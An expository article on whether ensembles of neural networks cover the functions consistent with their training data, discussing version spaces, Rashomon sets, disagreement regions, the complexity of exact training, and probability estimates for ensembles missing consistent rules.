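# How well neural network ensembles cover the functions consistent with their training data

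## What the data-consistent functions are and what it means to cover them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The examples never fully determine the function, because many functions give the correct label for every training example but differ on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data. Ensembles are often used to find the inputs that underspecification affects, since if networks that all fit the data disagree about an input, the data do not determine its label. Users of ensembles usually also want to infer that the data do determine the label where the networks agree. That inference holds only if the networks differ wherever the functions that fit the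 data differ.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both label every such photograph correctly, but they give opposite answers for a cow in a desert. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not on inputs from a different distribution ("off-distribution"). Lee and colleagues also mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A network could score well by detecting the drain, but it would then do badly on patients who had not yet been treated.

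### The functions that fit

The *hypothesis class*, $H$, is the set of all functions that a given kind of model can represent. For decision trees it might be every tree up to a certain depth. For a neural network it is every function that some setting of the weights produces. Given training examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, the *version space* is the part of $H$ that fits all of them:

$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

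The term comes from Tom Mitchell's work on concept learning in the 1970s. The functions in $V$ are the data-consistent functions.

Suppose an engineer wants to predict whether a beam breaks under a load $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Her hypothesis class contains only threshold rules, which predict that the beam breaks if $x \ge t$ and holds otherwise, for some unknown $t$. One beam held at 0.3 and another broke at 0.7. The rules with $0.3 < t \le 0.7$ fit both observations, so they make up the version space.

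Real data contain errors, and often no model in the class fits every example, in which case the version space is empty. The *Rashomon set* is the relaxed version. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines it as the models whose training performance comes close to the best in the class:

$$R(\theta) = \{f \in H : \hat{L}(f) \le \min_{g \in H} \hat{L}(g) + \theta\},$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the training data and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If one accepts any model within 1% of the best accuracy, then $\theta = 0.01$, as *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) puts it. With a hundred tested beams and a rule that gets all of them right, that tolerance also lets in every threshold that gets one beam wrong. At zero tolerance, when the best model makes no errors, the Rashomon set and the version space coincide. (The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's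 film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event.) Definitions vary between papers. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, count errors on test data and compare each model with a chosen reference model, so their Rashomon set need not contain the same functions as one built from training loss.

The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two functions in the version space give different outputs:

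$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h_1(x) \ne h_2(x) \text{ for some } h_1, h_2 \in V\}.$$

This definition is standard in active learning, the study of algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) states it this way, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies it to learning reward functions. In practice people often count only the points in a finite dataset, as *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) does. For the beams, the region is the open interval from 0.3 to 0.7, which contains 40% of loads if they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

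The size of the region depends heavily on the hypothesis class. If the engineer had allowed every function from loads to outcomes, the two observations would settle the outcome only at 0.3 and 0.7, and a perfect detector of disagreement would flag every other load. Large networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so the sensible target for an ensemble may be narrower than the full version space. It may include only the consistent functions that a person would seriously consider, like the animal rule and the background rule. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the class of functions it was measured against.

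### How a deep ensemble works

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random seeds. Each network is called a *member*. The usual recipe comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Each member starts from its own random weights and trains independently on the entire training set, in its own random order. The paper recommends five members. The loss is a proper scoring rule (cross-entropy is one), meaning that a network does best on average by outputting the true probabilities. An optional step adds slightly perturbed copies of the training examples.

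Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging, an older method that trains each member on its own random resample of the data, and found that it made performance worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and networks perform better with more data. Without bagging, the training objective doesn't reward differences between members, and only their starting weights and the order of the examples make them differ.

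To predict, one averages the members' probabilities:

$$p_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

Disagreement is a separate quantity, and there are several ways to compute it. The crudest is the vote split, a count of how many members favour each label. When the output is a number, one uses variance. If member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance of the ensemble is

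$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. The $\sigma_m^2$ terms are the randomness that the members predict in the labels themselves. The spread of the $\mu_m$ is their disagreement, and people read it as epistemic uncertainty, that is, uncertainty about which function is right.

For classification the corresponding quantity is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. With $S(p)$ for the entropy of a distribution,

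$$I(x) = S(p_E) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m S(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p_E).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement as the sum of these divergences, without dividing by $M$.

Suppose three of five ensemble members give "cow" a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1. The average is 0.58, with an entropy of 0.98 bits, and the mutual information is 0.51 bits. Now suppose all five give "cow" 0.58. The average and its entropy are the same, so the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases. But the mutual information is now zero, because every member has learned the same function, one that gives "cow" nearly even odds for this image.

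In the original experiments, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on images of handwritten digits and showed them images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added members, so the members disagreed on at least some of the letters. They agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. A flexible enough network could presumably fit every digit and still label that letter as something else, so the agreement is evidence of the members' shared tendencies more than of what the data settled. The paper describes an ensemble as an average over "multiple models consistent with the training data". That description fits the members, but the experiments had no reference for checking whether five of them represent the rest of the consistent models.

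### Two kinds of coverage

In the beam example, if training always puts the threshold midway between the beam that held and the beam that broke, five runs give five copies of $t = 0.5$, and more runs would add nothing. All five fit the data perfectly and make the same predictions everywhere, even though the data don't determine the outcome between 0.3 and 0.7. Real training also favours some functions over others. Lee and colleagues point out that every member of an ordinary ensemble is biased towards simple ones.

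Suppose instead that each run lands on a threshold at random, uniformly over the version space. The members disagree about a load exactly when it lies between the smallest threshold and the largest. $K$ random points cut the interval into $K+1$ gaps of equal average length, and the members disagree on all but the two outermost gaps. The expected share of the disagreement region on which they disagree is therefore

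$$1 - \frac{2}{K+1} = \frac{K-1}{K+1}.$$

On average, five ensemble members cover two thirds of the range, ten cover 82%, and 39 cover 95%. These figures assume the most favorable conditions, a single dimension and unbiased draws.

The share in that formula is *region coverage*, the fraction of the disagreement region on which the ensemble members disagree. *Function coverage* is how much of the version space lies close to some ensemble member. The distance between two functions is usually defined as the probability that they give different outputs on a random input, $d(h_1, h_2) = \Pr[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)]$. For threshold rules and uniform loads, this is the gap between the thresholds. If a gap of up to 0.05 counts as close, three possible ensembles for the beams compare as follows.

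| Thresholds in the ensemble | Function coverage | Region coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| One just above 0.30, one at 0.70 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.34, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 | 100% | 80% |

Neither number determines the other, and the gap between them can be much larger than this. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* considers a version space that contains the true function and $n$ others, each of which differs from it on a separate $1/n$ of the inputs. If $n = 1000$ and an ensemble consists of five copies of the true function, every function in the version space is within 0.001 of a member, so function coverage is excellent. But every input is in the disagreement region, and the ensemble's members agree on all of them. Each of the other functions added to the ensemble covers another thousandth of the region.

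The disagreement coefficient from active learning theory measures this. The functions within distance $r$ of a given function disagree on some region of inputs, and the coefficient is the largest value, over all $r$, of that region's probability divided by $r$. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) finds that it is 2 for thresholds, since rules within $r$ of a threshold $z$ can only disagree between $z - r$ and $z + r$. In the thousand-function example it is 1000. When the coefficient is small, having a member near every consistent function limits how much of the disagreement region a small ensemble can miss, but when it is large, the small differences between those functions and their nearest members can add up to a large part of the region.

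The distance between two functions also depends on the distribution the inputs come from. Lee and colleagues observe that two functions with almost no error on the training distribution give nearly identical predictions there. They therefore compare functions by their predictions on a set of unlabelled inputs from the distribution of interest, and treat two functions as the same if they agree on all of these. With two labels and $n$ such inputs, there are at most $2^n$ distinguishable functions, a large but finite number. Measuring how much of the version space is covered also requires a way to weight that space. Length is the obvious weighting for thresholds, but networks have no obvious equivalent.

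Which kind of coverage matters depends on what the ensemble is for. If the goal is to pick the intended function later, once more information is available, the ensemble needs function coverage. In the cow and camel case, a single labelled photograph of a cow in a desert is enough to choose between an animal classifier and a background classifier, but it doesn't help if every member classifies by background.

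Other people want an ensemble to warn them when a prediction is doubtful. Banerjee and colleagues study systems that pass doubtful predictions to a human reviewer, where the main danger is a wrong prediction that nobody reviews. This use needs region coverage, which two wrong members can provide if they contradict each other. In the beam example, the two thresholds at the ends of the interval flag every doubtful prediction, but they are a poor shortlist if the true threshold is 0.5.

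Banerjee and colleagues score an ensemble's consistency at an input by taking the averaged prediction's distance from the decision boundary and subtracting its sensitivity to small changes in the input. They prove, under assumptions about stability and smoothness, that this score approaches the score for the whole Rashomon set as the ensemble grows. The score for the whole set weights models by how often training produces them, so the result does not show that the ensemble covers the set. If training always lands on the midpoint, five members match the weighted set exactly but detect no disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues also warn that models may agree and still all be wrong.

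### Answering only when every remaining function agrees

If someone could write out the entire version space, an algorithm could flag doubtful inputs with a guarantee. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets up a framework for this. An adversary picks the true function from a hypothesis class that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either predict the output or return "I don't know". It observes the true output only after returning "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a small stated level. The number of "I don't know" responses must also stay under a fixed bound.

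For a finite class and noise-free observations, their enumeration algorithm keeps a list of every hypothesis that the observations have not ruled out. When an input arrives, it computes each listed hypothesis's output. If all the outputs agree, it returns that output. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know", observes the true output, and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, and none can occur once a single hypothesis remains, so there are at most $|H| - 1$ of them. The predictions are always right because the true function starts on the list and no observation can remove it, so any unanimous output is the true function's output.

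In an example from Li and colleagues, one patron of a bar is an instigator and another is a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker. A learner must predict from a list of who is present whether there will be a fight. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that knows the theory answers "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner without the theory would have to memorise the outcome for each of the 1,024 possible groups.

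A bar with three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, shows how the algorithm works. There are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. On the first night, Ann and Bob are there. The two pairs with Cal as peacemaker imply a fight and the other four imply peace, so the algorithm returns "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which means Cal must be the peacemaker and the instigator is Ann or Bob. The next night, Ann is there alone. The two remaining pairs disagree, and the algorithm returns "I don't know" again. There is no fight, so Bob must be the instigator, and every later prediction is right.

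If the initial list omits the true pair, Bob as instigator and Cal as peacemaker, only one pair remains after the first night, with Ann as the instigator. With a single hypothesis left, the algorithm always returns an answer. It wrongly predicts a fight when Ann is alone and peace when Bob is alone, and it never requests another observation that might correct it. Li and colleagues note that an empty list would reveal that the true function was missing. But the list can never become empty when there are only two possible outputs, because the algorithm says "I don't know" only when some hypotheses on the list predict each outcome, so some of them survive whichever outcome occurs. When the true function lies outside the class, the bound on "I don't know" responses still holds, but the predictions are no longer guaranteed to be accurate. Li and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

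Treating agreement within an ensemble as a sign that the answer is safe means checking whether a few of the consistent functions agree, instead of all of them. Five networks are very unlikely to include the true function. The inference can still hold if the ensemble has region coverage, meaning that its members disagree at every input where the consistent functions disagree. If the true function is one of the consistent ones, the members are then right wherever they agree.

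### Stand-ins for the missing list

Nobody can check that condition for a neural network by going through every function in its version space. *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) describes a learning algorithm that stores the version space explicitly, but says it can't be implemented directly in that form. Practical variants replace the stored version space with calls to an ordinary training procedure. Banerjee and colleagues call enumerating the Rashomon set infeasible. Lee and colleagues argue that our beliefs should cover the near-optimal functions as fully as possible, but say the set is too large for this in practice. Even deciding whether any consistent network contradicts a given prediction is computationally hard in the worst case.

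So researchers measure ensembles against stand-ins for the full set of consistent functions. Theorists work out which functions random initialisation can reach, or how many members an ensemble would need for a given amount of coverage. For small classes such as shallow decision trees, an exhaustive search can list every consistent function. For networks, long Monte Carlo runs can draw a large sample from the posterior, the probability distribution over models that results from updating a stated prior on the training data, though the sample depends on what the prior assumed. Other experimenters plant two or more features that agree on every training example, so that they know at least some of the functions a good ensemble should contain. Others train networks to contradict one another, which can find consistent functions that ordinary seeds never reach. For networks trained on everyday tasks,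 there is usually no reference beyond the networks' observed disagreement. If the networks all fit the training data, this disagreement gives a lower bound on the size of the disagreement region but no upper bound.

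## Deciding whether any consistent network disagrees on an input

With an ensemble, we check for disagreement among a few networks that fit the training data. The exact problem is to decide, given a training set $S$, a network $h$ that fits $S$, and a new input $x$, whether any other network in the hypothesis class fits $S$ but labels $x$ differently from $h$.

With two labels, this is a question about training. A network that fits $S$ and contradicts $h$ at $x$ is simply a network that fits one more example, $x$ with the opposite label. Writing $\bar h(x)$ for the label that $h$ does not give,

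$$x \in \mathrm{DIS}(V) \iff \text{some } g \in H \text{ fits } S \cup \{(x, \bar h(x))\}.$$

If a training procedure always finds a perfect fit when one exists and correctly reports when none does, a single run can determine whether any consistent network disagrees on a given input. With more than two labels, this takes one run for each alternative label. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, use this idea to build classifiers that may decline to answer. They prove that a classifier that answers exactly when all the consistent functions agree answers at least as often as any classifier guaranteed never to err.

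### A disagreement finder can train networks

Conversely, a disagreement finder can be used to train a network from scratch. A disagreement finder is a procedure that takes $S$, $h$ and $x$ and either returns a network in the class that fits $S$ and contradicts $h$ at $x$, or correctly reports that none exists.

The procedure starts with arbitrary weights and goes through the examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ in order, maintaining a network that fits the examples so far. If the current network labels $x_i$ correctly, the procedure keeps it. Otherwise, it calls the finder with the first $i-1$ examples, the current network and $x_i$. The network returned fits the first $i-1$ examples and disagrees with the current network on $x_i$. Since there are only two labels, it labels $x_i$ correctly and so fits the first $i$ examples. If the finder finds no such network, then no network in the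 class fits the first $i$ examples, so none fits $S$. The procedure makes at most $n$ calls to the finder.

In the beam example, suppose the starting rule is that beams break at loads of 0.9 or more. This rule fits the beam that held at 0.3 but not the one that broke at 0.7. One call to the finder returns a threshold above 0.3 and at most 0.7, which fits both beams.

The finder doesn't need to return a network. A procedure that returned only what Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm returns, either a unanimous label or "I don't know", could decide in $n$ calls whether any network in a class fits $S$. If its answer on an example is "I don't know" or the correct label, some network consistent with the earlier examples also labels this one correctly, so the examples up to that point still have a fit. If the answer is a unanimous wrong label, no network in the class fits $S$.

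So for binary labels, detecting disagreement perfectly is about as hard as training perfectly. The argument fails for three or more labels and for real-valued outputs, because a network whose output differs from a wrong one may still be wrong.

### The difficulty of exact training

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network in which $n$ binary inputs feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node gives one of two outputs, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete for this network. Proposed weights are quick to check, but a polynomial-time algorithm for this decision problem would give one for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

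The proof translates set splitting, a known NP-complete problem, into training data. The problem is to divide items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Each item becomes a negative example with a single 1 at that item's position. Each listed subset becomes a positive example with a 1 for every item in it, and the all-zeros point is also positive. Each of the two hidden nodes corresponds to a plane in the input space, and together the planes must cut every negative point off from the origin without cutting off a positive one. The items that the first plane cuts off form one group, and the rest form the other. If a listed subset fell entirely within one group, that group's plane would also cut off the subset's positive point, because that point is the sum of its items' points. Six further examples rule out other ways for the output node to combine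 the planes.

The labels here are binary, so the $n$-call argument applies, and a fast disagreement finder for this three-node network would give a fast algorithm for every NP-complete problem. Allowing some training errors does not remove the difficulty in general. Blum and Rivest cite Stephen Judd's earlier proof that training remains NP-complete for some irregular networks even if they only have to get two thirds of the examples right.

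Modern networks mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted input $z$. In *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) studied networks that add and subtract the outputs of $k$ ReLUs to fit real-valued targets. For a single ReLU, linear programming finds a perfect fit whenever there is one, although finding the best imperfect fit is NP-hard. With two or more ReLUs, finding a perfect fit is NP-hard even if one is known to exist. Because the targets are real numbers, these results don't transfer to disagreement through the $n$-call argument, but they do rule out a fast, exact way to check for disagreement by adding a contradicting example and retraining.

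Other results put exact training in a class that is probably harder still. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that exact training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with one hidden layer, but they chose the connections between neurons to make training difficult. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, extended the result to ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. With one output, the problem is NP-complete. They also showed that networks can fit some training sets of whole numbers perfectly only if certain weights are irrational.

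Because computers cannot store irrational weights exactly, *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) limits the number of bits in the weights. Training deep ReLU networks is then NP-complete, so finite precision removes only the extra difficulty of real numbers. Considering only networks whose weights are close to those of $h$ may not help much either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that verifying a network's behaviour becomes ∃ℝ-complete once each weight may vary within a small interval, even for networks that compute only linear functions.

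Exact training is possible in polynomial time for some very small networks. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) gives an algorithm for ReLU networks of fixed size in which each hidden neuron feeds only one other neuron. The algorithm goes through every way each neuron could divide the training inputs into those that activate it and those that don't, then solves for the best weights in each case. Its running time is the number of examples raised to a power proportional to $n w 2^w$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $w$ is the number of other neurons. For two inputs and four other neurons, $n w 2^w$ is 128.

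### Large networks can contradict each other almost anywhere

Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than data points can fit any labels, as long as no input appears twice with conflicting labels. With $n$ training examples and at least $n+2$ hidden neurons, the class can therefore fit $S$ together with any new input under either label. Every input outside the training set is then in the disagreement region, so the answer to the exact question is yes for all such inputs.

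In fact, a network needs far fewer spare neurons than that. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer that fits $S$, and choose a direction $u$ along which $x$ has a different position from every training input. Let $c = u \cdot x$. Three extra neurons can compute

$$b(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot z - c + \delta) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot z - c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot z - c - \delta).$$

This is a triangular spike that equals $\delta$ at $x$ and zero at any input whose position along $u$ is at least $\delta$ from $c$. If $\delta$ is small enough that the spike misses every training input, adding a multiple of $b$ can set the output at $x$ to any value without changing the outputs on the training inputs. So if $k$ hidden neurons are enough to fit $S$, then for each input outside the training set, a class that allows $k+3$ contains a network that fits $S$ and disagrees with $h$ at that input.

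If only size is limited, asking whether any consistent network disagrees on an input is therefore useful only when the limit is within two neurons of the smallest network that fits the training data. Finding that smallest network may also be hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that exactly minimising the number of neurons is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with a single input.

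A limit on the weights or on the steepness of the function does more to prevent disagreement. To reverse the label at $x$, the spike must be at least $|h(x)|$ high, so its slope must be at least $|h(x)|/\delta$, which is very steep if $x$ is close to a training input. Suppose every function in the class must output at least 1 on positive training examples and at most $-1$ on negative ones, and can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then every consistent function agrees with the training label at all inputs within $1/L$ of a training example. But this restriction does not make the computation easy, because the training sets that Bertschinger and colleagues construct have a perfect fit with a small $L$ whenever they have any perfect fit.

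One could also restrict the class to simple functions, such as those that use few features or have short descriptions. A spike at one arbitrary input makes a description longer without improving the fit. Or one could ask how probable the disagreeing functions are, given a prior over networks, instead of whether any exist. The spikes would still count, but a reasonable prior might give them almost no weight. The answer would be a number that depends on the prior.

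### Linear models, where the test is easy

For classifiers that separate two labels with a flat boundary, linear programming answers the question exactly. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, one asks whether any weights $w$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i, \qquad -h(x)(w \cdot x + b) \ge 1.$$

A consistent linear classifier contradicts a given classifier $h$ at $x$ if the training data remain linearly separable after adding $x$ with the label opposite to $h(x)$. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe the same test without a given $h$, which requires two checks, one for each label. The disagreement region can be large even though the test is easy. They also construct a distribution of inputs for which a linear classifier that must never err has to decline to classify every input.

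For some linear models with numerical outputs, you only need to check whether the input lies in the span of the training inputs. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) presents a system that translates phrases such as "area of Ohio" into logical symbols and outputs "don't know" unless all translation rules consistent with the training data agree. It represents a phrase as a row of word counts $x$ and a rule as a matrix $M$, so the translation is $xM$. If the rows of $X$ are the training phrases and the rows of $Y$ are their translations, the consistent rules are the solutions of $XM = Y$.

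When the entries of $M$ can be any real numbers, all the consistent rules agree on $x$ exactly when $x$ is a weighted sum of the training phrases. If $x = \alpha^\top X$, then $xM = \alpha^\top Y$ for every consistent $M$. For example, "area of Ohio" equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa", so training on those three phrases determines its translation. If $x$ is not such a sum, some direction is orthogonal to every training phrase but not to $x$, and changing $M$ along that direction alters the translation of $x$ without affecting the fit.

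Khani and colleagues also prove that comparing two rules can be enough to find every disagreement. They consider rules with no negative entries, pick one from the interior of the consistent set and draw another at random from a small ball around it. With probability 1, the two rules differ on every test phrase where any consistent rules differ. This two-rule ensemble therefore has complete region coverage, even though its members may be very close together. In the beam example, two random thresholds cover only a third of the disagreement region on average. The linear rules do better because their outputs are real numbers and any difference counts, however small, whereas a small shift in a threshold changes labels only for loads close to it.

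That sensitivity causes trouble when the data contain errors. If a rule only has to fit approximately, almost any slight change to it is allowed, and the consistent rules no longer agree on any input. Khani and colleagues can avoid this by requiring whole-number entries, but then each test requires solving two integer programs, which is NP-hard in the worst case. Dropping the whole-number requirement is safe when the data are clean. The system answers less often because more rules are consistent, but if all the rules in this larger set agree on an answer, so do all the rules in the smaller one. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, their system made no errors and recovered 70% of the logical symbols, even though the data violated some of its assumptions.

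The same method can certify agreement for certain neural networks. Blum and Rivest consider a three-node network whose output node computes exclusive-or, so its output is positive when exactly one hidden node is active. Training this network is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a single threshold node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify any data that the network can, and linear programming can train it. If the single node can't fit $S$ with the label of $x$ reversed, then neither can the network, so all the consistent networks agree on $x$. If it can, this test doesn't settle whether they agree.

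### Training a network to disagree

For most networks, no known relaxation of this kind is tight enough to be useful, so researchers search for disagreement directly with an ordinary optimiser. El-Yaniv and Wiener developed a version for noisy data in *Agnostic Selective Classification*. They train a classifier normally, then train another that must give $x$ the opposite label. They call the resulting increase in training error the disbelief index. A small index means the data hardly favour one label over the other, so the classifier should decline to answer.

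They tested the disbelief index with linear support vector machines, which look for a boundary that leaves a wide margin between the classes. To force the opposite label, they added $x$ to the training set with ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They took the median index over 11 random resamples of the data because single values were noisy. On five of six medical datasets, the disbelief index did better than the usual method of declining inputs close to the boundary, and on the sixth the difference was not statistically significant. On the Pima dataset, declining more inputs steadily reduced the error to zero with the disbelief index, but never below 8% with the usual method.

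Retraining for every input takes a lot of compute, so one can instead train a single network, often called a critic, to contradict $h$ on many inputs at once. This is harder than contradicting $h$ on each input separately. If $h$ puts the beam threshold at 0.5, a threshold of 0.35 contradicts it at a load of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.65 contradicts it at 0.6, but no single threshold does both. A critic may therefore fail on some inputs only because no single consistent network can contradict $h$ on all of them.

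Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to estimate how badly $h$ might do on a new distribution $Q$ after training on distribution $P$. The disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, g) = \Pr_Q[h(x) \ne g(x)] - \Pr_P[h(x) \ne g(x)].$$

If $f^*$ is the true labelling function, the error of $h$ on $Q$ equals its error on $P$ plus $\Delta(h, f^*)$. Because $f^*$ is unknown, Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic $g$ to make $\Delta(h, g)$ as large as possible and use that value instead, with a correction for the finite sample. Suppose $h$ has an error of 5% on $P$, and the critic contradicts it on 30% of inputs from $Q$ and 2% from $P$. Before the correction, the bound on the error of $h$ on $Q$ is $5 + 30 - 2 = 33\%$. The bound holds if $\Delta(h, f^*)$ is no larger than $\Delta(h, g)$, which Rosenfeld and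 Garg think is plausible because the true function was not chosen to contradict $h$.

A poor search makes the bound look better. If the optimiser had found a critic that contradicted $h$ on only 10% of inputs from $Q$, the same calculation would have given 13%. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that underestimating the discrepancy in this way can give a tight bound that the true error exceeds. The same concern applies when forced disagreement is used to detect harmful shifts in the input distribution, as in Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan's *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

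Any network that fits every example in $S$ and contradicts $h$ at $x$ proves that $x$ is in the disagreement region, and both conditions are easy to verify. If forced disagreement fails to find one, there may be no such network, or the optimiser may have missed it, so a failed search doesn't prove that every consistent network agrees with $h$ at $x$.

### Why worst-case hardness still matters

Engineers routinely fit very large networks to their training data, so worst-case theorems may seem irrelevant. Abrahamsen and colleagues concede much of this. Their proof uses a contrived architecture, requires the exact optimum and assumes exact arithmetic. They describe the result as an indication of practical difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns against concluding from such a theorem that small networks cannot be trained in practice.

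Later work by Bertschinger and colleagues uses a standard architecture, and later work by Doron-Arad and Mossel uses finite precision, which addresses some of these objections. Accepting a small error helps in some cases. When a perfect fit exists, Goel and colleagues can train a sum of $k$ ReLUs with bounded weights to within an error of $\epsilon$, in time polynomial in the number of inputs and examples if $k$ and $\epsilon$ are fixed. But the time grows exponentially with roughly $k^3/\epsilon$, which is 10,000 for ten ReLUs and an error of 0.1.

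The networks that train most easily tend to be large, and for large networks the exact question is trivial. When the class is narrow enough for the question to be useful, experience with large networks is weaker evidence that training will find a fit. Easy training is also evidence only about cases where a fit exists. Trusting agreement requires knowing that no consistent network disagrees, and gradient descent never establishes this. Abrahamsen and colleagues observe that many solvers for NP-complete problems, unlike standard network training, can certify that a problem has no solution.

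The hardness theorems give no estimate of how often a search misses a disagreeing network on ordinary data, and such misses could be rare. To measure the miss rate, an experimenter needs cases where a disagreeing network is known to exist.

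## Counting consistent functions against ensemble size

In the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and the background both match the label in every training example, which researchers call complete correlation. Each feature equals 1 if it suggests a cow and 0 if it suggests a camel. The training data determine the output when both features are 1 and when both are 0, but not for a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Four functions of these two features alone are therefore consistent with the data. One follows the animal, one follows the background, one outputs "cow" only if both features are 1, and one outputs "cow" if either is 1.

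Now suppose that $m$ features all equal the label in training. There are $2^m$ possible patterns of ones and zeros, and the training examples contain only two of them, all ones and all zeros. A consistent rule can give either label to each of the other $2^m - 2$ patterns, the mixed ones, so the number of consistent rules is

$$2^{2^m - 2}.$$

If every cow photograph also has a fence, a cloudy sky and a watermark, and no camel photograph has any of these, then $m = 5$ and about a billion rules fit.

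Most of these rules are strange. For example, one classifies by the animal except when there is a fence but no watermark. A person would probably consider a much shorter list, such as the monotone rules, whose output never switches from "cow" to "camel" when a feature changes from 0 to 1. The list of rules that use only one feature is even shorter.

| Features | Mixed patterns | All consistent rules | Monotone rules | One-feature rules |
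|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 16,384 | 166 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 7,579 | 5 |

With five features, an ensemble whose five members each use a different feature contains every one-feature rule, but only about one in 200 million of all the rules that fit the training data.

### The odds of missing a rule

Networks trained from separate random seeds are independent draws from whatever distribution over functions the training procedure produces on that dataset. If a single run finds a particular rule with probability $p$, then $K$ members all miss it with probability

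$$(1-p)^K.$$

If a rule turns up in 1% of runs, an ensemble of five has a 95% chance of missing it, and an ensemble of a hundred has a 37% chance. A 95% chance of finding it takes 299 members. For a rule that turns up in a fraction $p$ of runs, the same chance takes about $3/p$ members, or about 3,000 for a rule that turns up once in a thousand runs.

The formula also limits what one can infer when all the members learn the same rule. If five runs all follow the background, a rule that follows the animal could still have a probability of up to 45% per run, because five runs would miss a rule with that probability about 5% of the time.

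An ensemble can miss features even when training is perfectly balanced. If each run picks one of the five features with equal probability, all five members miss the animal about a third of the time, and it takes 11.4 runs on average to see every feature at least once. If each run instead picks uniformly from all the consistent rules, seeing every rule takes about 304 runs on average for three features and about 23 billion for five. There is no reason to expect real training to be balanced, and experiments with planted features measure how unequal the probabilities are.

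The odds of detecting disagreement are different, because many rules can contribute to it. Let $q$ be the probability that a run produces a function that labels some input $x$ "cow". The members all agree on $x$ with probability

$$q^K + (1-q)^K.$$

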